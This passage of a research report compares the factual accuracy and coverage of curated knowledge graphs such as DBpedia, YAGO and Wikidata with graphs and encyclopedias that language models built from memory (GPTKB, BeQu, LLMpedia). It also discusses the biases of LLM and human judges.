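where a is the graph's true accuracy, S is the share of correct triples that the judge accepts, and F is the share of wrong triples that it accepts. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52 percent of the correct triples and 18 percent of the wrong ones, which gives 0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.47. Llama accepted 75 percent of the correct triples and 57 percent of the wrong ones, which gives 0.72. Llama's estimate was closer to the truth, although it let through more than half of the errors. On a set of sports facts from NELL, Llama came within 3 points of the human figure (88 percent against 91) and again accepted 57 percent of the wrong triples.

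If researchers have people check part of the sample to measure S and F, they can rearrange the formula to calculate the true accuracy as (accepted − F) ÷ (S − F). With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, this gives (0.47 − 0.18) ÷ (0.52 − 0.18), or 85 percent. They have to measure S and F again for each graph, because these rates change with the material. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 82 percent of the correct triples from NELL but only 52 percent of those from DBpedia.

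Even the direction of the error varies. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024), an earlier paper on the same DBpedia project, reports that language models tended to overestimate the graph's accuracy and performed about as well as low-quality human annotators.

These results are a reason for caution about model judges in general, but they probably overstate the problem for current ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are much stronger. A judge with search results can also check an obscure fact by reading a snippet, without having to know the fact already.

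The 2026 paper also describes a safer way to use weak judges. Marchesin and colleagues had the four models vote on every triple, used the votes to group entities by expected accuracy, and drew a sample from each group for people to check. The accuracy estimate used only the human verdicts, so a model's mistakes could make the work slower but could not bias the result. The method cut the number of triples people had to check from 116 to 54 for NELL, and from 224 to 195 for DBpedia.

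Ojha and Talukdar raise a more basic objection to automatic judges. They argue that if a program could reliably tell correct triples from wrong ones, the graph's builders could have used it during construction to leave the wrong ones out. The objection is strongest when the judge and the builder draw on the same knowledge, as when one language model checks another from memory. It is weaker when the judge searches the web, because the builders of the GPTKB graphs deliberately had the model answer without looking anything up. Builders may also leave out such a judge because of the cost of the tens of millions of searches needed to check every triple.

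### Where the evidence comes from

A judge or annotator who searches the web for a person, town or film will very often find Wikipedia near the top of the results, and sometimes Wikidata or a site that copies from either. This affects the comparison in two ways.

Checking facts against Wikipedia favors DBpedia and YAGO, because many of their facts come from it. If an infobox gives the wrong birth year, DBpedia's copy will match the article and be marked correct. The check measures how well the software extracted the data, not whether the data are true. For YAGO's first paper, in 2007, human judges compared random facts with text from the matching Wikipedia pages. The paper reported an accuracy of about 95 percent and made clear that Wikipedia was the standard.

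It also lowers the measured accuracy of graphs built from model memory wherever they go beyond Wikipedia. For example, a model might correctly recall a minor architect's teacher from a scanned local history. If Wikipedia has no article on the architect, the search returns a few unrelated pages and the judge finds the triple unsupported, while an equally correct fact about a famous architect passes easily. The measured accuracy of such a graph therefore depends partly on how much of it overlaps with Wikipedia.

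Leaving Wikipedia out of the search results would reduce the first effect but could make the second worse, since the remaining pages contain even less information about obscure subjects. Checking against primary sources, such as birth registers, would avoid both effects but take far longer than 25 seconds per fact.

### How accurate are DBpedia and YAGO?

The estimates for the curated graphs cover different releases and use different definitions of an error. For comparison, the table includes NELL, which is built automatically from web pages.

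| Graph | Sample | What counts as an error | Result | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, 2013 study | not given | quality problems in general | about 12% wrong | Yao and Barbosa, citing Zaveri and colleagues |
| DBpedia, release 2015-10 | 9,344 facts about 2,936 entities | lay annotators voted it incorrect | 85% correct | Marchesin and Silvello |
| DBpedia, live version, 2025–26 | 1,243 triples about 50 prominent entities | the triple doesn't clearly make sense | about 81% acceptable | Andrade and colleagues |
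| YAGO2 | 1,386 facts | crowd workers judged it incorrect | 99% correct | Ojha and Talukdar |
| NELL, sports only | 1,860 facts | crowd workers judged it incorrect | 91% correct | Ojha and Talukdar |

The oldest DBpedia figure is a 2013 estimate by Amrapali Zaveri and colleagues that 12 percent of triples had quality problems, cited in *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (Yao and Barbosa, 2021). Zaveri's team also checked whether facts were relevant and consistent, so some of those triples may be awkward or useless but not false.

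The 85 percent figure is the best available for factual accuracy, because the sample is large and several people judged each fact. With 9,344 facts, the Wilson range is less than a point either way, or slightly more after allowing for several facts per entity. However, the project's method gives priority to facts that are useful for other applications, so the sample may not represent DBpedia as a whole. The release is from 2015, and the annotation study appeared in 2024. If annotators marked facts that had gone out of date as incorrect, the figure would be too low for DBpedia in 2015.

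Andrade and colleagues asked a different question, which was whether a triple makes sense. Their guidelines tell annotators to call a triple valid even if it is factually inaccurate. They first ran an automatic check that compares the types of the subject and object with the types that the relation expects. The triple (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad) fails because Baghdad is a city and not an occupation. For 1,000 random entities, with 5,830 triples, the check gave these results:

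- 2,796 triples (48 percent) had matching types.
- 1,994 (34 percent) had no conflict, but DBpedia lacked some of the type information needed to be sure.
- 1,040 (18 percent) had a conflict.

Some of the conflicts come from badly defined relations, so the 18 percent is not an error rate. DBpedia's relation for academic discipline expects an academic journal as its subject, so the correct triple (Albert Einstein, academic discipline, Physics) counts as a conflict. Other conflicts arise because entities have the wrong type. Yao and Barbosa estimate that 27 percent of DBpedia's broad type labels were wrong in the 2016-10 release.

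Two of the researchers then read 1,243 triples about 50 prominent entities. Their published recall figures imply that they accepted about 1,008, or 81 percent, and marked the rest as invalid or unsure. A random sample would probably have scored higher, because this one had at most ten triples per relation for each entity, which kept common and mostly correct relations such as birth place from dominating. The result still suggests that many of DBpedia's faults come from turning infobox text into triples. For example, Wikipedia's text about Ibn al-Tilmidh, a twelfth-century physician, was sensible, but the extraction software probably took the wrong part of it as his occupation.

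YAGO2's accuracy of 99.20 percent (1,375 of 1,386 facts) is higher than the 95 percent that YAGO's creators reported for the first version. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the YAGO2 sample covers only 16 relations and the version is newer. The YAGO2 figure also can't be assumed to apply to current versions of YAGO, which start from Wikidata instead of Wikipedia. NELL's 91 percent covers only sports, so the table doesn't show that NELL is more accurate than DBpedia.

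About one in seven or eight of DBpedia's facts seems to have been wrong or unusable a decade ago. People who test language models against a curated graph often assume it is more accurate than that. If a tenth of the reference triples are wrong, even a model that knows every true fact will appear to make mistakes.

### What is known about Wikidata's accuracy

The sampling studies above cover DBpedia, YAGO and NELL, but not Wikidata. The broadest study of Wikidata's quality, by Shenoy and colleagues in 2021, counted three signs of problems across the whole graph, which then had 1.15 billion statements.

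Shenoy and colleagues' first sign of low quality is deletion. They compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata, starting in October 2014, and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not put back, about one for every 15 statements still in the graph. Many of the removed statements were not false. An editor may replace "Pamela C Rasmussen" with "Pamela C. Rasmussen", or move a value to a more suitable relation. To allow for this, the researchers counted a removal as a sign of low quality only if the value had disappeared or changed substantially. More importantly, the removed statements are no longer in Wikidata. A high number could mean that the graph contained many errors or that its editors are good at finding them.

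They also counted 10 million deprecated statements, just under 1 percent of the total. Editors give this rank to claims that newer information has replaced or that are now known to be wrong. These statements are still in the graph, but users who know about ranks can filter them out with one condition in a query.

The remaining sign is the breach of a constraint, a rule that editors have written for a relation. For "occupation", the subject must be a person, an animal, a fictional character or one of a few other classes, and the object must be an occupation, a position or something similar. Wikidata had 30 types of constraint, and Shenoy and colleagues checked five. Breaches are useful for finding mistakes, but they correspond poorly to false statements. A true statement can break a rule that is too narrow, and the false statement that Vannevar Bush was born in Chicago would satisfy every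 rule about types, because Bush is a person and Chicago is a place.

None of the three counts can be turned into a percentage of correct statements, so any comparison between a language model's graph and Wikidata that relies on them lacks an accuracy figure for Wikidata. DBpedia's 85 percent is a poor substitute because Wikidata's editors enter or import statements directly, without the infobox extraction that seems to cause many of DBpedia's faults. Bulk imports can also introduce errors, however, and a single bad import can affect thousands of statements.

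Measuring Wikidata in the same way would be inexpensive. At 70 seconds per statement, one person could check 400 randomly chosen statements in about eight hours, enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points, whatever its true value. Marchesin and colleagues (2026) put the cost of checking 224 DBpedia triples much higher, at $3,837, but they price each verdict at $5.71, which Paulheim calculated as the cost of writing a statement in Cyc. With three annotators working 2.6 hours each, that comes to about $500 an hour per annotator.

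Choosing what to sample would be harder, because scholarly records would make up more than a third of a random sample of items. Measuring accuracy for the people, places and organisations that a language model's graph also covers would require a separate sample that excludes scholarly records.

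## How accurate are the facts a language model states from memory?

The published share of true triples in the GPTKB graphs rose from 31 percent in the first version to 75.5 percent in v1.5 and about 93 percent in GPTKB 2.0. Much of the rise is due to changes in how the researchers checked the triples. About nine in ten triples in GPTKB 2.0 are probably true. Other models tested on a common set of entities scored from 28 to 93 percent, and the highest-scoring model stated only about four facts per entity.

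### Three graphs, three evaluations

For the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 triples and searched the web using each triple's subject and object as search terms. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B then labeled each triple with one of the four labels, based on the top five snippets.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) uses the same judge and kind of search for v1.5. It takes 100 triples from each layer of the graph and drops the label "implausible".

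For GPTKB 2.0, the researchers let the judge write its own search queries and gave it the graph's one-sentence description of each subject. One researcher also labelled 200 triples by hand.

| Graph | Who judged | Triples checked | True | Plausible | Implausible or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | Llama 3.1 70B | 1,000 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 100 per layer | 75.5% | 5% | 19.5% |
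| GPTKB 2.0 | LLM judge with its own searches | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | a member of the research team | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 3% |

One member of the GPTKB 2.0 team labelled 200 of its triples and found 189 (94.5 percent) true, with a Wilson interval of about 90 to 97 percent. A second member labelled 100 of the same triples and found 90 percent true, with an interval of 83 to 94 percent. The two agreed on 90 of those 100 triples, but they would have agreed on about 85 by chance because both labelled most triples true.

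Some of the labels are debatable. Hu and colleagues count the triple (*The Theory of Wages*, main subject, unemployment) as false because John Hicks's book is about how labour markets set wages, but another annotator might have called it plausible.

The researchers also checked whether the entities exist. In the first GPTKB, the judge could verify 74 percent of them from search results, found 9 percent plausible and could not verify 17 percent. Many of the invented names were fictional characters that the model generated by continuing a numbered series, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", or "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". The verifiable share was 85 percent in v1.5. In GPTKB 2.0, it was 92 percent according to the LLM judge and 96 percent according to the human annotator, both of which had access to the descriptions.

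### How much of the rise comes from measuring?

The first GPTKB is 31 percent accurate if only true triples count as correct, and 92 percent accurate if plausible ones count too. For v1.5, which was built with a much stronger model, the figures are 75.5 and 80.5 percent. The share of false triples rose from 7 to 19.5 percent.

If the plausible triples are left out, 79 percent of the rest were true in both the first GPTKB and v1.5. The two versions differed in the share of triples that the judge could settle from the snippets. In the first GPTKB, it settled 39 percent of all triples and rated 31 percent of all triples true. In v1.5, these shares were 95 and 75.5 percent.

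There are two likely reasons. GPT-4o-mini's triples were often vague (its second most common relation was "features", with 2 million triples), and a search rarely confirms or contradicts a vague statement. The judge may also have used the labels differently once there were three instead of four. Nobody has put triples from both graphs through the same check, so it isn't clear how much each reason contributes.

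The descriptions make a similar difference for GPTKB 2.0. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, a paper about the graph's website, report what happened when the judge saw each triple without the subject's description. The true share fell from 92.8 to 80.0 percent, and the false share rose from 0.5 to 7.7 percent. These figures match the average of three judges, whose separate results are in the team's main paper:

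| Judge, without descriptions | Search queries | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed template | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | written by the judge | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | written by the judge | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

Nearly all of the increase in false triples comes from Llama 4 Scout, which labelled triples false where the other two judges would usually have labelled them plausible. The fall in true triples appears with all three judges and in checks by people. While choosing a model for the project, the team checked 200 of GPT-5.1's triples by hand without descriptions and found 83.5 percent true, 11 percentage points below the later hand check.

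A description can raise the score for a good reason or a bad one. The good reason is that it can show which person or thing an ambiguous name refers to. For example, at least two noblewomen were called Eleonora Gonzaga. One married a duke of Urbino, and the other married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II about a century later. Someone checking a triple about Eleonora Gonzaga's husband needs to know which woman it concerns.

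The bad reason is that a language model wrote the description. If the description is wrong, the model's triples will tend to agree with it, because it was in the prompt for those triples, and the judge may then accept the whole set. Hu and colleagues mention this risk. One way to separate the two effects is to have a person write descriptions for the sampled subjects from outside sources.

Part of the improvement still seems to be real, with larger models producing a much higher share of facts that a web search can confirm. In trial runs for the first paper, Hu and colleagues found that 69 percent of triples from Llama 3.1 70B and 80 percent from GPT-4o were true, compared with 31 percent in the full run with GPT-4o-mini.

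The closest comparison between v1.5 and 2.0 is the 75.5 percent for v1.5 against the 79.9 percent for 2.0 with Llama 4 Scout as judge, since both judges used fixed search queries and saw no descriptions. The gain of about four points probably understates the improvement, because 2.0 separates entities with the same name. Without a description, a judge can confuse Munich the film with Munich the city and reject a true fact about one of them. In v1.5 both are one entity, so a fact about either can pass.

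The share of plainly false triples in GPTKB 2.0 is more certain. It was between 0.5 and 2 percent in every check except Llama 4 Scout's.

### What kinds of mistakes are there?

To see what goes wrong, Ghosh and colleagues read random triples from v1.5 until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. They sorted them into three groups:

- **Wrong object (32 triples, 64 percent).** The subject is real, but the object is wrong and usually something related. One triple gives William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley did represent Ohio in Congress, but for the 17th district, and he died in 1901.
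- **Doubtful subject (9 triples, 18 percent).** The subject doesn't exist, is ambiguous or is very obscure, such as "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)".
- **Doubtful relation (9 triples, 18 percent).** The triple (*Connections*, has method, tt0078588) looks like nonsense, but tt0078588 is the television series' identifier in the film database IMDb.

These shares are rough because they come from only 50 triples. The Wilson interval is 50 to 76 percent for the share of wrong objects and 10 to 31 percent for each of the other groups.

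The doubtful relations probably come from the program that merged similar relation names, not from the model's memory. In the *Connections* example, GPT-4.1 recalled the identifier correctly, and the program most likely replaced a sensible relation with a wrong one. If the 50 triples are typical of the 24.5 percent that the judge did not confirm, bad merging lowered v1.5's accuracy by about four percentage points (0.18 × 24.5). In GPTKB 2.0, a model decides on each merge, which may have avoided some of this loss.

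Some facts in the group with doubtful subjects are probably correct. A John Stewart who died in 1811 may well have existed, and someone who checked a regimental history might have confirmed the triple.

The wrong objects are often close to the truth. In the first GPTKB, the number of children listed for Vannevar Bush was off by one. In another entry that Hu and colleagues looked at, most of the triples were correct but the spouse was invented.

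### Twenty models on the same entities

The GPTKB figures cover a handful of OpenAI models, and each graph contains different entities. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested 20 models from several companies on the same entities in September and October 2026. Their benchmark, BeQu, works in four steps:

1. They drew 10,000 random Wikipedia articles, leaving out short ones, entities with fewer than 10 statements on Wikidata, and names that a language model rated as too ambiguous or uninformative.
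2. For each entity they saved the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, about 19,000 words on average.
3. They gave each model the GPTKB prompt for 500 of these entities.
4. For a sample of 1,000 triples per model, a program picked the ten most relevant passages from the saved pages. A judge, Google's Gemma 4 26B, decided whether the passages support the triple, contradict it or leave it open (neutral).

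Precision here is the share of supported triples. The researchers sampled an entity and then one of its triples, so each entity counts equally regardless of how many triples a model produced about it. They repeated the test five times per model, and the results varied little.

Averaged over all 20 models, 64 percent of triples were supported, 24 percent were neutral and 11.5 percent contradicted. The range is wide:

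| Model | Triples per entity | Supported | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 27.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 54.3% | 18.1% |

Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 88.7 percent. Every commercial model except Gemini 3 Flash scored above about 73 percent, and every model with openly available parameters scored below that. Companies have since released stronger models.

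The contradicted triples resemble the wrong objects in v1.5. Models gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977 instead of 1970, and gave the Belgian photographer Marie-Françoise Plissart's nationality as French. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 credited the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the sources contradicted both claims.

Many of the neutral triples are probably true. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, but the passages mentioned only Kolkata. The saved pages also contain only part of what the web has on each entity. When the researchers collected 200 pages for each of 100 entities, 20 pages held about 41 percent of the information. BeQu's precision is therefore closer to a lower limit on the share of triples that are true than to an estimate of it.

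### Accuracy and quantity

GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, had the highest precision because it produced only four triples per entity. Fewer than four of these were supported. Gemini 3 Flash had much lower precision but produced roughly 29 supported triples per entity, along with about 16 unsupported ones. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when choosing a model for GPTKB 2.0. In their hand check, 86.5 percent of GPT-5 Nano's triples were true, compared with 83.5 percent of GPT-5.1's, but GPT-5 Nano's median answer had 8 triples and GPT-5.1's had 47. They chose GPT-5.1 for its much greater coverage.

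Giordano and Razniewski also tested whether changing the prompt could make a model more careful. They ran these tests with the models' reasoning (the working-out a model does before it answers) switched off. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's precision was about 71 percent, compared with 84 percent with it.

- **Asking for fewer facts** helped a little. GPT-5.4's precision rose to 78 percent when the prompt suggested 5 to 10 facts for popular subjects instead of 50 to 100. Suggesting 25 to 50, as the GPTKB 2.0 prompt does, gave 73 percent.
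- **Fixing the list of relations** helped more. With a short list from Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to label their data, GPT-5.4 reached 84 percent. It also stated only 8 triples per entity instead of 25.
- **Asking for relations first** made things worse. With LMCRAWL's two-stage prompts, GPT-5.4's precision fell to 52 percent. A model that has to fill in a named relation may be more likely to guess.

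More reasoning doesn't always make a model more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 11 triples per entity with 85 percent precision at low reasoning effort, and 23 triples per entity with 77 percent precision at high effort.

They also tested nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 200 entities, which helps show how much of GPTKB's improvement came from better models. Precision stayed between 75 and 88 percent and did not rise steadily from one generation to the next, but the number of known facts that the models stated grew. All of these entities have Wikipedia articles, so the newer models may still have an advantage on more obscure ones.

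### How good is BeQu's judge?

Giordano and Razniewski checked their judge in three ways. They first gave it 7,479 triples that another model had extracted from the entities' own Wikipedia articles, and it accepted 91.5 percent. They then replaced the objects in 3,065 of these triples with objects from other entities, which could produce a triple like (Vannevar Bush, birth place, Kyoto), and it accepted 2.2 percent. Finally, they compared 200 of its verdicts with a person's. These matched for 84 percent of the verdicts used for precision and 75 percent of those used for recall, or about 80 percent overall.

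The first two rates can be used to correct for a judge's errors, as in the DBpedia example. The corrected figure for GPT-5.4 is (0.844 − 0.022) ÷ (0.915 − 0.022), or 92 percent. It is 59 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and 28 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

The correction is only approximate. It gives an impossible 101 percent for GPT-5 Nano, so the judge must accept a larger share of this model's correct facts than the correction assumes, presumably because they are the best documented. The judge is also likely to miss more real errors than the 2.2 percent suggests, because models tend to give a related object or a date a few years out, which is harder to reject than an object from an unrelated entity. However, the judge accepted only 56 percent of triples extracted from web pages. Some of those were off-topic, and for others the program picked the wrong passages, a problem that would also lower the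 scores of models that state facts from outside Wikipedia.

### Facts about things that don't exist

BeQu includes 100 names that the researchers made up, such as Valdora Strait, the Gulf of Varennes and U-Bahn Dresden (Dresden has no underground railway). The right answer to each is an empty list. None of the three models that Giordano and Razniewski tested managed it every time:

| Model | Names with invented facts (of 100) | Invented triples | Triples per name answered |
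|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 wrote about half as much about an invented name as about a real entity. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote more about an invented name, 45 triples against an average of 37, so readers can't tell from the length of its answers that a subject is invented.

This matters more for a graph than for a single question, because the GPTKB loop relies on empty answers to weed out bad names. If the model invents an entity as the object of one triple and then describes it when prompted, the graph gains a set of false triples, and some of their objects may also be invented. However, people invented the test names, so the rates may differ for names that a model invents.

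### Articles instead of triples

A triple can't include an explanation or express doubt, so a model might be more accurate when it writes ordinary prose. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 Mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles from memory. The process was much like GPTKB's. It also started with Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the subjects of later ones.

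An accuracy check used a random sample of 1,000 model-written articles. Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the subjects. For each of these, GPT-4.1 Nano split the model-written article into up to ten claims and compared each claim with the Wikipedia article. On average, 68.4 percent of the claims were supported, 1.2 percent refuted and 30.5 percent unverifiable.

Another check compared the articles with 133 selected websites, such as government sites and academic publishers, excluding Wikipedia. Usable pages were found for 779 of the 1,000 subjects. For those subjects, the pages supported 56.5 percent of claims and refuted 0.7 percent.

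A person then reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and counted 37 claims as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as unverifiable. At least 9 of the judge's 33 refutations were therefore wrong, and the true share of refuted claims may be lower than 1.2 percent.

An unverifiable claim can still be false, because a source can refute a claim only if it covers the same point. If the model invents an exhibition that a minor painter held in 1987, no page will refute it, and the claim will count as unverifiable. The unverifiable claims therefore don't show that the model is almost never wrong and Wikipedia is merely incomplete, though Saeed and Razniewski lean toward that conclusion when they write that the gap comes from unverifiability and not from falsehood.

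The supported share fell from 94 percent one step from Vannevar Bush to 56 percent six steps away, while the refuted share stayed at 2 percent or less. These results fit either reading. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper on the encyclopedia's website, are more cautious and say that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

An early trial shows how much the choice of subjects affects measured accuracy. It used the same model and settings but covered only 5,000 articles and stayed close to its starting point. In a sample from that run, 89.5 percent of claims were supported. The 69 and 80 percent from the trial runs for the first GPTKB were probably raised for the same reason.

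Both teams contrast their results with scores of around 90 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On MMLU, a model only has to recognise the right answer among four. Stating a fact without options to choose from is harder, and the entities in these graphs are often more obscure than those in exams. The gap is therefore not evidence that MMLU scores are inflated.

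### How does this compare with the curated graphs?

Only a few of these results are comparable with the figures for curated graphs. The fairest comparison is between GPTKB 2.0 and DBpedia, because in both cases people judged whether individual triples were true. The two annotators of GPTKB 2.0 judged 94.5 and 90 percent of its triples true, while lay annotators judged 85 percent correct in DBpedia's 2015 release. The GPTKB annotators belonged to the team that built the graph, and they used descriptions written by the model. Without descriptions, the figure was 83.5 percent. GPTKB 2.0 is therefore probably about as accurate as DBpedia was a decade ago, but the evidence is too weak to rank one above the other.

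YAGO2's 99 percent accuracy is higher than any figure for a graph built from model memory, though that figure covers only 16 relations. Ghosh and colleagues write that v1.5 is significantly less accurate than human-curated resources, but they give no figures for those resources. The 75.5 percent accuracy of v1.5 is 10 points below DBpedia's, though part of that gap could come from the judge.

No such comparison is possible with Wikidata, because the broad quality study of it did not produce an accuracy figure. LLMpedia's results aren't comparable either, because its claims are sentences and its judge left at least 30 percent of them undecided.

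BeQu comes closest to applying the same test to human-written and remembered facts. Its judge accepted 91.5 percent of the triples taken from Wikipedia articles and 84.4 percent of those GPT-5.4 produced from memory. For entities with a Wikipedia article, the gap was only about seven points, even though the Wikipedia triples had the advantage that their source articles were among the saved pages.

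DBpedia and the model differ in the kind of mistakes they make as well as the number. Many of DBpedia's mistakes come from misread infoboxes, like the physician whose occupation is Baghdad, and a program can find them by checking that each value is the right type. The model's typical mistake is a congressman assigned to the wrong district or a birth year that is seven years off. Type checks miss these mistakes, and finding them requires a source that states the correct fact.

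## How much do these graphs cover that Wikidata lacks, and how much do they miss?

More than a third of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are missing from Wikidata, and about nine in ten of those are real. But GPTKB 2.0 contains only about 1 percent of Wikidata's items. Models also leave out most of the information on the web about any one entity, including some facts that they can state when prompted differently.

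Coverage can mean the number of entities in a graph, the number of facts about each entity, or recall (the share of an outside reference set that the graph contains). GPTKB 2.0 has far fewer entities than Wikidata but more facts per entity.

### Entities and facts per entity

Wikidata has about 19 times as many entities as GPTKB v1.5, the largest of the GPTKB graphs, and 72 times as many as GPTKB 2.0. The order changes when the number of facts is divided by the number of entities:

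| Graph | Calculation | Facts per entity |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 1.6 billion ÷ 115 million | 14 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | 100 million ÷ 6.1 million | 16 |
| GPTKB 2.0, all entities | 38.4 million ÷ 1.6 million | 24 |
| GPTKB | 101 million ÷ 2.9 million | 35 |
| GPTKB 2.0, entities the program asked about | 38.4 million ÷ 1 million | 38 |

Hu and colleagues give the average for GPTKB 2.0 as 38.4. This excludes about 600,000 entities that appear only as objects in other entities' triples and for which the graph has only a name and a description.

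Wikidata's average of 14 is a poor measure of how well it describes a typical person or town. More than a third of its items are scholarly articles, whose records follow a template (title, authors, journal, date). Hu and colleagues warn against a simple size comparison for this reason.

All entities in the BeQu benchmark have at least 10 Wikidata statements, but Giordano and Razniewski report that 62 percent have fewer than 20, 33 percent have 20 to 49, and only 5 percent have 50 or more. GPT-5.1's median of 47 triples per entity is therefore more than Wikidata has on most such entities. Part of the difference comes from the prompt, which suggests how many facts to give.

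For the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues also compared the graph's 41 triples about Vannevar Bush with Wikidata. More than 10 were not in Wikidata, including his affiliation with the US government, his invention of the concept of hypertext, and an incorrect number of children. The comparison is inexact because the two graphs name relations differently and GPTKB's objects are wordier. It also doesn't show how many of Wikidata's statements about Bush are missing from GPTKB.

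### How many entities are new to Wikidata?

The share of entities that researchers could not find in Wikidata has fallen with each version of GPTKB:

| Graph | Sample | Not found in Wikidata | Not found, but verifiable on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | 2,000 subjects | 69.5% | at least 43% |
| GPTKB | weighted average over layers | 63% | at least 37% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | 100 entities per layer | 57% | at least 42% |
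| GPTKB 2.0 | 1,000 entities | 36.8% | 33% |

Both figures for the first GPTKB, 69.5 and 63 percent, come from the same paper. Hu and colleagues got the 69.5 percent by searching Wikidata for each subject's name. They found an exact match for 24 percent and a similar name for another 6.5 percent, and counted the rest as apparently new. With 2,000 subjects, the sampling error is only about two points either way, so the 63 percent probably comes from a different matching rule or from the weighting of layers.

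Ghosh and colleagues found that, on average, 43 percent of the entities in a layer of v1.5 were also in Wikidata, and that the share fell with distance from Vannevar Bush. If the average counts every layer equally, it overstates the share for the whole graph, because the outer layers are much larger.

Hu and colleagues mention only briefly that they checked whether each GPTKB 2.0 entity exists in Wikidata, so they may have treated near matches differently than in the first paper. The graph's one-sentence descriptions should also have made it easier to match entities by what they are and not just by name.

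Several faults in the early graphs made them look more novel than they were, so the fall from 69.5 to 36.8 percent doesn't show that newer models contain knowledge of fewer unusual entities.

Duplicates can inflate the count of entities that Wikidata lacks. The first GPTKB has five entities for the river Elbe (The Elbe River, River Elbe, Elbe River, river Elbe and Elbe). Wikidata has one, so a search for exact names can count several of the five as new. The run for GPTKB 2.0 produced 2.3 million different names for 1.6 million entities, and even after merging, Hu and colleagues found a leftover duplicate for 5 of 100 entities they checked.

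Name matching can also make a graph look less novel than it is, because an entity such as the film *Munich* can match a different Wikidata entity with the same name.

Invented entities are the other big source of distortion, because they always count as new to Wikidata. The last column of the table corrects for this. In the first graph, 74 percent of entities were verifiable on the web and 37 percent were in Wikidata, so at least 37 percent (74 − 37) were verifiable but not in Wikidata. The corrected figures range from 33 to 43 percent, a much narrower range than before. Duplicates still inflate the figures for the first two graphs.

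For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues took the sampled entities that they had not found in Wikidata and checked whether each one exists. They could verify 90.5 percent, judged 4.9 percent plausible and found no evidence for 4.6 percent. For the graph as a whole, they could verify 96 percent of entities, so invented entities are more common among those not found in Wikidata but still rare. This check did not cover whether the triples about the entities are true.

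New entities tend to be marginal. In GPTKB 2.0, 62.5 percent of them occur only once in the graph, compared with 55.6 percent of all entities. Some are probably new because the model splits things into more entities than Wikidata's editors do. The graph has 309 entities called Faculty of Law, each for a different university, and 113 called Terminal 1. If Wikidata has an item for a university but none for its law faculty, the faculty counts as new, although few people would call that a gap in Wikidata.

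### How much of Wikidata is missing?

The papers on GPTKB report how much of each graph is in Wikidata, but not how much of Wikidata is in each graph. For GPTKB 2.0, the published figures are enough to work it out:

- 63.2 percent of its 1,592,185 entities are in Wikidata, or about 1.01 million.
- In July 2026, by Ghosh and colleagues' figures, Wikidata had 45.5 million scholarly articles and 77.3 million other items, or 122.8 million in all.
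- GPTKB 2.0 therefore contains about 0.8 percent of all Wikidata items (1.01 ÷ 122.8).
- Without the scholarly articles, the share is about 1.3 percent (1.01 ÷ 77.3).

The same calculation for v1.5 gives 2.6 million entities, or 2.1 percent of all Wikidata items and 3.4 percent of those that aren't scholarly articles. These are upper limits, because v1.5 has more duplicates and the 43 percent is probably too high. Adding all 586,000 new entities from GPTKB 2.0 would make Wikidata only about half a percent larger.

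The low share is due more to the size of the run than to gaps in what the model contains, since a model can often give facts about entities the run never reached. In BeQu, Claude Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort returned an empty list for only 15 of 500 entities. These entities were easier than random Wikidata items, though, because BeQu leaves out poorly documented and ambiguous ones.

### Do different models cover the same things?

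In a random sample of 1,000 subjects from LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that GPT-5 Mini wrote from memory, 56.7 percent had a Wikipedia article. The share was 92 percent for subjects two steps from the starting point and 51 percent for those six steps away.

Saeed and Razniewski looked for the other 433 subjects on their selected websites and found usable pages for 311. Those pages supported 57.6 percent of the model's claims, about the same as the 56.5 percent for all subjects with usable pages. So the model's articles seem about as well supported for subjects outside Wikipedia as for those in it, at least where usable pages exist. The remaining 122 subjects could be obscure or invented.

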